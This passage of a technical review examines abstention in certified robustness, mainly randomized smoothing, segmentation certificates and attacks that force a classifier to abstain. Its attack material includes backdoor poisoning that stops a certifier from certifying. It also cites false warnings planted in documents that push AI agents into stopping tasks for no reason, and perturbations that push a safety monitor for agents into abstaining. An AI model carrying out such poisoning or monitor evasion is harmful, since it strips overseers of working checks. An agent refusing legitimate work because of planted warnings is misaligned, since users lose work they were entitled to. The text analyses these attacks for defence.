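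Maho and colleagues attacked smoothed versions of the network ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images. They used three attacks that use only the returned class, with up to 2,000 queries each. The perturbations these attacks found were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. An attacker who knows the network's weights could probably find shorter ones, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest attacks.

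They also found that the classifier resisted these attacks better with fewer votes. The attacks use binary search to find the boundary, and random answers near the boundary cause errors in the search. However, fewer votes help an attacker who wants to force abstention. At σ = 0.5, the zone inside R where PREDICT may abstain is 0.035 wide with 10,000 votes and 0.36 wide with 100. Maho and colleagues didn't test forced abstention because their classifier always answers.

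If PREDICT ran on the 200 votes of Li's intrusion detector, with the same σ of 0.25 and α of 0.001, the abstention zone would be about 0.13 wide. A connection with unanimous votes has a certified radius of 0.456, and PREDICT would still return a class for perturbations of up to about 0.33.

Li assumes an attacker who can shift each of the 14 controllable features in CIC-IDS-2018 by up to 0.05, which allows a total distance of 0.05 × √14 = 0.19. The LLaMA3 model classified 69% of the connections correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The certified radius would have to be at least 0.31 to also guarantee that the detector does not abstain.

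### Overloading the fallback

When a classifier abstains, the input goes to a fallback, which may be a simpler model, a slower and more precise check, or a person. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that an attacker can trigger this fallback. In one scenario, a sticker on a road sign stops a self-driving car from certifying what the sign means, so the driver has to take over. In another, an attacker hides a harmless piece of code in many apps, so the app store's malware detector abstains on all of them and its human reviewers can't keep up.

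They describe the cost of such an attack with two formulas, in which a is the abstention rate. If the fallback is less accurate than the model, the average usefulness of the system is

(1 − a) × usefulness of the model + a × usefulness of the fallback.

If the fallback is as good but more expensive, the average cost per input is

cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an input. If the network takes 1 unit of time, a person takes 1,000, and a person handles every abstention, raising the abstention rate from 1% to 90% raises the average time per input from 11 units to 901.

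The attacker adds a few images to the training data, each with a small white square in one corner and a random label. The network doesn't learn a stable prediction for images with the square, so the certifier usually fails on them, while results on ordinary images stay the same. In an experiment on handwritten digits, adding 0.5% of such images cut the share of certifiable predictions on images with the square from 88.3% to 8.9%. Adding 1% cut it to 3.5%, although another experiment with apparently the same settings gave 15.6%. On traffic signs, with a network trained specifically for certification, the share fell from 83% to 41%.

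The 95-percentage-point drop in certified robustness that the abstract attributes to poisoning 1% of the data comes from an experiment in which the attacker controlled the whole training process. That network still correctly classified 98.6% of the images with the square, but the certifier couldn't certify any of them at the largest perturbation size, so all of those correct predictions would have gone to the fallback.

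Lorenz and colleagues tested certifiers that compute bounds layer by layer through the network, and only conjecture that similar backdoors would work against randomized smoothing. The conjecture is plausible, because random labels should also split a base classifier's votes. The answering radius wouldn't help much here, because a white square of 4 × 4 pixels on a black background is a perturbation of length 4, far outside the radii in the table above.

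They conclude that the fallback must handle the system's full load and call for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force abstention. The answering radius provides a guarantee of this kind for individual inputs under small test-time perturbations.

Drawing more votes after an abstention, under a plan that splits α in advance, would narrow the zone where PREDICT may abstain. But going from 100 to 10,000 votes takes a hundred times as much computation, so an attacker who submits many images near the boundary could overload the computers instead of the reviewers.

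### Noticing a forced abstention

Later work has found similar weaknesses in other systems that may decline to act. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted false warnings in documents that AI agents read. One model wrongly stopped on 86.3% of the tasks when told to put caution first, compared with 9.8% without that instruction. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) considers an operator that secretly makes its own model uncertain about particular people, so that the operator can refuse them service and cite the model's caution as the reason.

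Fitted perturbations made *ConfGuard* (2026), a safety monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, abstain on 96.1% of queries. The paper calls this attack loud because the operator can tell from a sudden rise in abstentions that something is wrong, but may not notice when an attack changes an answer.

That is true of an attack on the whole system, but not of an attack on a few inputs. PREDICT with 100 votes abstained on 12% of unperturbed ImageNet images, so a single abstention is weak evidence of an attack. *Position* does not discuss forced abstention, but it argues that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable, actionable information current certification provides. A certificate can't show that an input is clean, because an attacked input can have one too. The paper also recommends giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because certificates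 help an attacker work out where the class changes. The same information would help an attacker who only wants to force an abstention.

### Whether abstaining is safer

A common reply is that forcing an abstention is hardly a successful attack, because abstaining is better than answering wrongly. *Playing it Safe* (2019) adopts this view in its definition of adversarial error, which counts wrong answers on perturbed inputs but not abstentions, so abstaining under attack carries no penalty.

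If abstentions are penalized, whether abstaining is better than guessing depends on how close the perturbed input is to the boundary. The next table compares PREDICT with a procedure that always returns the class with the most votes, breaking ties at random. It uses 100 votes and the worst case for σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, where R = 0.64. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and the last column gives the abstention penalty below which PREDICT does better.

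| Distance | Majority vote is wrong | PREDICT abstains | PREDICT is wrong | PREDICT is better if an abstention costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 87% | almost never | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 26% | 99.6% | almost never | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 83% | 99% | 0.8% | 0.83 |

At distance 0.5, the majority vote is right almost 99% of the time, so PREDICT's abstentions are worthwhile only if an error is at least about 70 times as bad as an abstention. At 0.7, g has changed class and the certificate no longer applies, but PREDICT still prevents nearly all the wrong answers. Abstention is therefore most useful just outside the certified radius. Much further out, the wrong class wins by a large margin, so PREDICT returns it, as the majority vote does.

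*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) shows that the option to abstain, if used optimally, never leaves a decision-maker worse off, since one can always choose never to abstain. This holds whatever the penalty for abstaining, and even if people manipulate their inputs. But PREDICT doesn't abstain optimally in this sense, because its threshold depends on α and the votes, not on how harmful an error or an abstention would be. An operator who finds abstentions too harmful can raise α or draw more votes to reduce them.

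The harm caused by an abstention also depends on who or what handles the input instead. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in businesses, argues that an abstention rate alone isn't enough to judge whether a system is acceptable, because it doesn't show what happens to the cases passed on. People may handle those cases worse than expected. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that clinicians made significantly more false-negative errors when told that the AI had abstained.

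An attack can also make abstentions more harmful. If an app store's reviewers can check 200 apps a day, the first 200 abstentions take some of their time, but every further one delays an app or lets it through unchecked. An estimate of the harm per abstention based on the usual abstention rate is therefore too low during such an attack.

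## Certificates that treat abstention as an output

PREDICT and CERTIFY abstain when there is too little evidence about g, which itself always returns a class. Other systems build abstention into the classifier, so a certificate can cover abstention too. For example, it can guarantee that no small perturbation makes the classifier abstain, or it can allow abstention and guarantee only that no small perturbation makes the classifier return a different class.

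The table shows the three places where abstention can happen.

| Where | What it means | Do more votes remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test on the votes | g has a class, but the sample doesn't identify it | usually |
| The base classifier's votes | f can't classify one particular copy of the input | no, but g still returns a class |
| The definition of the smoothed classifier | abstaining is the exact output for this input | no |

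### Base classifiers that decline to vote

Levine and Feizi, in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, show the base classifier one vertical band of an image at a time. Some bands contain nothing useful. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background, many are entirely black. A network that has to choose a class will choose an arbitrary one for a black band, and probably the same one for every black band. Levine and Feizi therefore let the network vote for a class only if its score for that class is above a threshold, so it may vote for no class.

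The certificate compares vote counts directly. If each band is s pixels wide, an attacker's patch of m by m pixels touches at most m + s − 1 bands. In each of these bands, the attacker can remove a vote for the leader and add one for a rival. The leader therefore stays ahead if its lead is more than 2(m + s − 1) votes. (A lead of exactly that size is enough if the leader also wins ties, which go to the class listed first.)

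An MNIST image is 28 pixels wide, so it has 28 bands. With bands two pixels wide and a 5 by 5 patch, a certificate requires a lead of more than 12 votes. Suppose 14 bands show part of a 7 and the other 14 are black. If the network votes "1" on every black band, the vote is tied at 14 and there is no certificate. Abstaining on those bands makes the vote 14 to 0, which is enough for a certificate.

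Letting the network abstain raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%, when each method used its best band width. On CIFAR-10 the increase was only from 57.4% to 58.1%, probably because every band of a natural photograph contains some information. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstention, because the threshold also lets the network vote for several classes at once.

The effect was largest when the network saw only a small square of each digit. When the network had to pick one class for every 4-by-4-pixel square, the final prediction was correct for 12.8% of unperturbed images. With a threshold, it was correct for 87.3%.

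The smoothed classifier itself never abstains. If no band produces a vote, every class has zero votes and the tie goes to the class listed first. This seems to have happened with squares of up to 3 by 3 pixels, where every threshold gave no certificates and the same 9.8% accuracy, which is about the share of zeros among the digits.

### Abstaining votes and the runner-up bound

Abstentions by f don't help CERTIFY as it stands, because the procedure bounds the runner-up's probability by 1 − p_A. This bound counts every vote outside the top class, including abstentions, as a vote for a single rival class.

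Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues (2022) change this bound in *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers*. An ordinary classifier behind a denoising network is often quite uncertain about the denoised images, so they train a "rejector" that can turn a vote into a rejection. Däubener and colleagues explain that if p_v is the probability of a rejection, the runner-up's probability is at most 1 − (p_A + p_v).

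Whether this helps depends on which votes the rejector removes. The table gives an example with σ = 0.5 and exact probabilities.

| Rejector | Top class | Rejected | All other classes | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Removes mostly votes for other classes | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Removes 30% of votes at random | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

With a rejector, the top class needs a majority of only the votes that aren't rejected. Rejecting individual votes can therefore make the whole system abstain less often. An image whose true label gets 45% of the votes fails under CERTIFY, but passes if the rejector removes enough of the other 55%.

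Sheikholeslami and colleagues report "considerable improvements" in accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, especially at medium and high noise levels, with no loss of robustness. This fits the table, since strong noise leaves more images without a majority class. In *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) say certified accuracy can still be improved for pretrained classifiers on high-dimensional data as σ increases.

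Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have since become common denoisers for this purpose, but a rejector is still needed. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), denoising in several steps is slow and lets errors accumulate, so the denoised image can differ substantially from the clean one.

### "Uncertain" as a class

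Däubener and colleagues let the smoothed classifier itself return "uncertain". They compute an uncertainty score from the base classifier's output on each noisy copy of the input, such as the entropy of its class probabilities. If the score reaches a threshold, that copy's vote goes to "uncertain" instead of a class. The smoothed classifier returns whichever option, including "uncertain", is most likely to get a vote.

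Suppose the smoothed classifier returns class A at x. Let p_A be the probability of a confident vote for A, p_v the probability of "uncertain", and p_B the highest probability among the other classes. Däubener and colleagues define two radii.

- Within R_CC, the prediction stays *consistent and confident*, meaning the classifier keeps returning A: R_CC = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(max(p_B, p_v))).
- Within R_NCL, there is *no confident label change*, meaning the classifier returns either A or "uncertain": R_NCL = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_v) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

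With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for "uncertain" and 0.1 for the strongest rival, R_CC is 0.19 and R_NCL is 0.64.

R_CC covers attacks that try to make the classifier return "uncertain", but not abstentions caused by the test on the votes, which need the separate allowance described in the previous section. R_NCL is meant for cases where only a confident mistake is dangerous, such as misreading a stop sign. A classifier that always returned "uncertain" would have a perfect R_NCL, so R_NCL is informative only alongside R_CC or accuracy.

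R_CC follows directly from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, because "uncertain" is one more class. It can be larger than R, the radius without an uncertainty option, when "uncertain" takes most of its votes from the wrong classes. For example, if class A has probability 0.60 and a rival has 0.40, R is 0.13. If "uncertain" takes 0.05 from A and 0.15 from the rival, the probabilities become 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, and R_CC is 0.20.

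### Why the second radius needs a different rule

The proof for R_NCL replaces p_A with p_A + p_v and otherwise repeats the original argument. This shows that, within the radius, A and "uncertain" together remain more likely than any rival. But the smoothed classifier compares each of them with the rival separately. If A has probability 0.3, "uncertain" has 0.3 and a rival has 0.4, the classifier returns the rival, even though the first two add up to 0.6.

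This can happen inside the claimed radius. Take a base classifier that returns B on one side of a flat boundary and divides the other side between A and "uncertain" with a second, perpendicular boundary. Suppose the probabilities at x are 0.36 for A, 0.34 for "uncertain" and 0.30 for B. The smoothed classifier returns A, and with σ = 0.5, R_NCL is 0.26. Moving x by 0.14 straight toward B's region changes the probabilities to about 0.31, 0.29 and 0.40. The smoothed classifier now confidently returns B, at roughly half the distance R_NCL was supposed to guarantee.

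The proof holds for a classifier that counts A and "uncertain" as one option. Däubener and colleagues' sampling procedure merges the two when it estimates R_NCL. But a user who receives a perturbed input doesn't know the original input's class, and so doesn't know which class to merge with "uncertain".

Two rules avoid this problem because they don't refer to the original class:

- Return the leading class only if its lead over every other class is larger than the probability of "uncertain". Otherwise return "uncertain".
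- Return a class only if it has more than half of all votes, counting the uncertain ones. Otherwise return "uncertain".

Under either rule, B can win only if its probability exceeds the combined probability of A and "uncertain", which is impossible within R_NCL. However, both rules return "uncertain" more often than the original rule.

One can also keep the original rule and use a smaller radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Within this radius, A remains more probable than every other class, so only "uncertain" can overtake it. In the example with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the radius is 0.38 instead of 0.64.

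### How much the radii change

Däubener and colleagues tested existing networks without retraining them and set each uncertainty threshold so that it lowered accuracy on a validation set by at most 1%. The next table gives the average change per image relative to R for two uncertainty scores, entropy and the margin between the two highest class probabilities. CCAT is a classifier trained to become less confident as inputs move toward adversarial examples, and ViT is a vision transformer. Both take their input from a diffusion denoiser.

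| Dataset and model | σ | R_CC, entropy | R_NCL, entropy | R_CC, margin | R_NCL, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues' network | 0.25 | −2.7% | +3.9% | −9.0% | +14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 0.3 | −8.6% | +13.7% | −11.8% | +20.9% |
| ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' network | 0.25 | −1.2% | +1.0% | −5.0% | +9.2% |
| ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' network | 0.5 | +0.5% | +1.6% | −3.7% | +9.6% |
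| ImageNet, ViT | 0.5 | −1.3% | +3.0% | −1.4% | +13.2% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 20.93% larger" for the second radius comes from the best combination of model and score in these experiments. It is the average gain over that model's images, not the largest gain on any one image.

The 20.93% is less impressive because it averages relative changes, so an image whose radius grows from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as a 100% gain. Also, when the same CCAT model used entropy, its average radius grew by 13.7%, but its certified accuracy at distance 0.4 rose only from 45.4% to 46.7%.

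The other problem is the gap in the proof. R_NCL is much larger than R mainly when many votes are uncertain, which is also when adding p_v to p_A matters most. The measured gain applies to the merged classifier. Either of the two corrected rules would return "uncertain" for some images that now get a correct answer, and nobody has measured how many.

The R_CC figures don't have this problem, and those for ImageNet are encouraging. For Cohen and colleagues' network at σ = 0.25 with entropy, R_CC equaled R on 86% of correctly classified images, was smaller on 13% and was larger on 1%. On the unchanged images, almost none of the noisy copies were uncertain. The CCAT model on CIFAR-10 did worse at σ = 0.3, with a smaller radius on 87% of images and a larger one on 8%.

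Making "uncertain" a possible output also helps with inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Däubener and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier 200 pictures of telephones and keyboards, and it returned "uncertain" more often than on ordinary test images. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' system can't do this, because its smoothed classifier has to output a class.

### A threshold above one half

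In segmentation, a certificate for the whole image would have to abstain or shrink its radius to that of the worst pixel. Fischer and colleagues avoid this by defining a smoothed classifier that can abstain on individual pixels. This classifier returns a pixel's top class if that class's vote probability exceeds a threshold τ of at least one half, and otherwise abstains.

All the pixels with an answer then share one radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). At σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and 0.41 for τ = 0.95. A higher τ gives a larger radius but more abstentions.

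Fischer and colleagues' theorem is slightly too strong in stating that the thresholded classifier gives these pixels the same class everywhere within the radius. If a pixel's top class has probability 0.76 and τ is 0.75, a tiny perturbation may lower the probability to 0.74, making the thresholded classifier abstain. The theorem holds for the ordinary smoothed classifier, which has no threshold, because the top class keeps a majority throughout the radius.

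The thresholded classifier has a different guarantee, which holds for perturbations twice as large. For any perturbation smaller than 2σΦ⁻¹(τ), or 0.34 in the example with τ = 0.75, the classifier either keeps the pixel's class or abstains. It can return another class only if that class's probability rises from below 1 − τ to above τ, which takes a perturbation of at least that size.

If p_A is known to be well above τ, the classifier is also guaranteed not to abstain within a distance of σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With p_A = 0.9, τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, this distance is 0.15. The thresholded classifier therefore has counterparts to both of Däubener and colleagues' radii, without the gap in their proof.

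### Testing two million pixels

SEGCERTIFY, the procedure for estimating this classifier, follows CERTIFY. The image experiments used ten noisy copies to choose each pixel's candidate class and at least 100 fresh copies to test it. Each noisy copy supplies one vote for every pixel, so the number of model runs doesn't grow with the number of pixels. For each pixel, SEGCERTIFY uses a one-sided binomial test of the hypothesis that the candidate's probability is at most τ, and returns the candidate class if the test rejects that hypothesis.

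Each image in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, has about 2.1 million pixels (1,024 by 2,048). Testing each pixel at α = 0.001 would allow up to 2,100 false certificates per image on average, so Fischer and colleagues limit the probability of even one to α.

The Bonferroni correction does this by testing every pixel at α/N, where N is the number of pixels. With 100 votes and τ = 0.75, a single pixel tested at 0.001 needs 89 votes for its candidate, but it needs 98 if the 0.001 is divided across 2.1 million pixels.

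Holm's correction is less strict and gives the same guarantee. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and abstains on that pixel and all later ones.

Suppose an image has four pixels with p-values of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.002. At α = 0.001, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.00025 for every pixel, so only one pixel gets a class. Holm's thresholds are 0.00025, 0.00033, 0.0005 and 0.001, so three pixels do.

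To see why this is safe, suppose m of the N candidates do not really exceed τ. The probability that any of these m has a p-value of α/m or less is at most α. If none does, Holm's procedure can't pass any of them, because when it reaches the first one, it has passed at most N − m other pixels and the threshold is at most α/m. The tests need not be independent, which matters because all the pixels share the same noisy images.

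Fischer and colleagues found little difference between the two corrections. On Cityscapes, Bonferroni usually led to at most 0.3 percentage points more abstentions than Holm, and the largest difference was 1.7 points. On Pascal Context, a set of more varied photographs, they saw no difference worth reporting. They attribute this to most pixels having probabilities far from τ. Also, even after 90% of the pixels have passed and Holm's threshold is ten times Bonferroni's, the number of votes required falls only from 98 to 97.

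The number of votes also limits how high τ can be. Even a pixel whose votes all agree fails the test unless τⁿ is at most α/N. For a Cityscapes image at α = 0.001, τ can't exceed about 0.81 with 100 votes, 0.93 with 300 or 0.96 with 500. In an experiment with 300 votes, certified accuracy fell gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed, which matches this calculation.

Fischer and colleagues suggest that users who can tolerate a few wrong pixels limit the probability of more than b false certificates, instead of the probability of any false certificate. In a simulation with a million components, allowing a single error greatly reduced the number of unnecessary abstentions.

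### Abstention rates in segmentation

The table shows the share of pixels on which SEGCERTIFY abstained, averaged over 100 images from each dataset. In the rows marked "quarter", the procedure shrank each noisy image to a quarter of its width and height before running the network.

| Dataset | Scale | τ | Votes | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | quarter | 0.75 | 100 | 7% | 9% | 13% |
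| Cityscapes | quarter | 0.95 | 500 | 11% | 12% | 20% |
| Cityscapes | full | 0.75 | 100 | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Pascal Context | quarter | 0.75 | 100 | 13% | 17% | 27% |
| Pascal Context | quarter | 0.95 | 500 | 30% | 39% | 61% |
| Pascal Context | full | 0.75 | 100 | 22% | 34% | 41% |

Shrinking the image averages out some of the noise, so it reduces abstention most at high σ. At σ = 0.5 on Cityscapes, it also raised certified accuracy from 34% to 82%. Fischer and colleagues had also trained the network only with noise at σ = 0.25, not at the higher levels.

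Many of the abstentions have little effect on accuracy. At half scale and σ = 0.25, SEGCERTIFY abstained on 6% of Cityscapes pixels, but its accuracy was 88%, compared with 89% for the base network without noise or certificates. Most of the abstentions were on pixels that the network would have misclassified or that belong to classes the benchmark doesn't score.

Abstention was more common when labeling the parts of three-dimensional objects, each given as 2,048 points. With σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 and 1,000 votes, SEGCERTIFY abstained on 32% of points. Noise can move a point from one part of the object to another, so the correct label itself becomes unclear. When the network also received the surface direction at each point, with no noise added to it, the rate fell to 16%. With τ = 0.99 and 10,000 votes, the two rates rose to 78% and 60%.

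### Coarser classes instead of abstentions

If a pixel's votes split between "car" and "truck", the system could still certify that the pixel shows a vehicle. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz, Schiele and Fritz, 2024) arranges the classes in a hierarchy and falls back to a coarser class when a pixel is unstable.

The probability of a coarse class is the sum of the probabilities of its members. If "car" has probability 0.5 and "truck" has 0.4, neither passes a threshold of 0.75, but "vehicle" passes with 0.9. The sum is valid here, unlike in R_NCL, because the output is the merged class. The level of the class hierarchy has to be chosen without looking at the votes used for the test. Otherwise each pixel is effectively tested several times, and the correction for multiple testing has to count every test.

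The fallback helps only when the competing classes have something useful in common. At the edge between a road and a pedestrian, the most specific class that covers both may be too general for a self-driving car to use.

### Certified explanations

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) applies the threshold τ to attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. Tiny perturbations can change these maps drastically without changing the predicted class.

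They turn each map into a segmentation with two classes, calling the K% of pixels with the highest scores "important" and the rest "unimportant". They then compute the map for 100 noisy copies of the image and run SEGCERTIFY's tests, which certify each pixel as important or unimportant, or abstain. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the certificates hold up to a distance of 0.10. As in segmentation, they apply to the majority label, so a new thresholded map of a perturbed image could contain more abstentions.

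Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. The best methods overall were RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, and LRP, which traces the output back through the layers. For the other methods based on backpropagation, almost every pixel was an abstention in maps computed at the input layer.

A low abstention rate, and so a high share of certified pixels, can mean only that an explanation map is stable, not that it highlights the right part of the image. Two gradient-based methods had very high shares of certified pixels at the network's final layer because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. To test whether the certified pixels were in the right place, Anani and colleagues joined four images into one and asked for an explanation of one of the four classes. The two methods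 placed their certified "important" pixels in the right quarter no more often than chance.

### Rejection without sampling

Some certified classifiers reject inputs without using random votes. Däubener and colleagues describe a method by Leino and colleagues (2021) in which the model abstains on inputs within a distance ε of its decision boundary. The method uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the difference between two class scores can change by at most L per unit of distance, a lead of more than Lε can't disappear if the input moves by ε or less.

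If the classifier answers only when the leading score exceeds every other score by more than Lε, two inputs with different answers must be more than 2ε apart, because the difference between the two classes' scores has to change by more than 2Lε from one input to the other. A perturbation of up to 2ε can therefore cause a rejection but not a different answer, as with the threshold τ.

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, train a classifier together with a detector that can reject inputs. They use interval bound propagation, which bounds the values each layer of the network can take over all allowed perturbations. To certify "same class or reject", a method of this type must show that at every perturbed input, either the original class or rejection beats every other class. The mistake in the claim about R_NCL is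 treating it as enough for the two to beat the others in combination.

These deterministic guarantees have no failure rate and need no votes, so they never abstain because a sample is too small. But the training needed to obtain useful bounds usually lowers accuracy. Däubener and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as they knew, deterministic methods were still less accurate than methods based on randomized smoothing.

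A system can also be fragile despite a guarantee of "same class or reject". *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* points out that several earlier definitions of robustness, including the one used by Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, accept the rejection of *any* perturbed input. Under these definitions, a classifier that rejected an image after an invisible change to one pixel would be perfectly robust, even though anyone could stop it from answering. To rule this out, a certificate needs a counterpart to R_CC, a distance within which the classifier still answers.

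### Returning several classes

When the votes don't clearly favor one class, a classifier could return a short list instead of abstaining. Gupta and Nagel's 1967 method does this by keeping every class within a fixed number of votes of the leader. After a vote of 55 to 45 between "beagle" and "foxhound", PREDICT abstains at α = 0.001, while this method returns both, ruling out the other 998 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

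Lists can also be much more robust than single answers. Suppose "beagle" has a vote probability of 0.50, "foxhound" has 0.40 and no other class has more than 0.02. CERTIFY abstains because no class has more than half. At σ = 0.5, the full radius formula certifies "beagle" only within a radius of 0.06. But "beagle" stays ahead of every class except "foxhound" within a radius of 0.51, so g returns one of those two classes anywhere in that radius.

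The list is guaranteed to contain g's answer, which may not be the true label. Conformal prediction builds lists meant to contain the true label. It uses labelled examples to decide how long the lists must be to include that label for, say, 90% of new inputs on average. Robust versions enlarge the lists so that the guarantee still holds under perturbations up to a chosen size. As with selective classification, this guarantee is an average over inputs, whereas the guarantee for the list of candidates for g(x) holds for each input separately.

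A list of two dog breeds is more useful than an abstention to someone sorting photographs. But a system that must take one action, such as braking or not braking, may have to treat a list containing both options as an abstention. An attacker can also make the lists longer with a perturbation that splits the votes, and a list of hundreds of classes is little more informative than an abstention.
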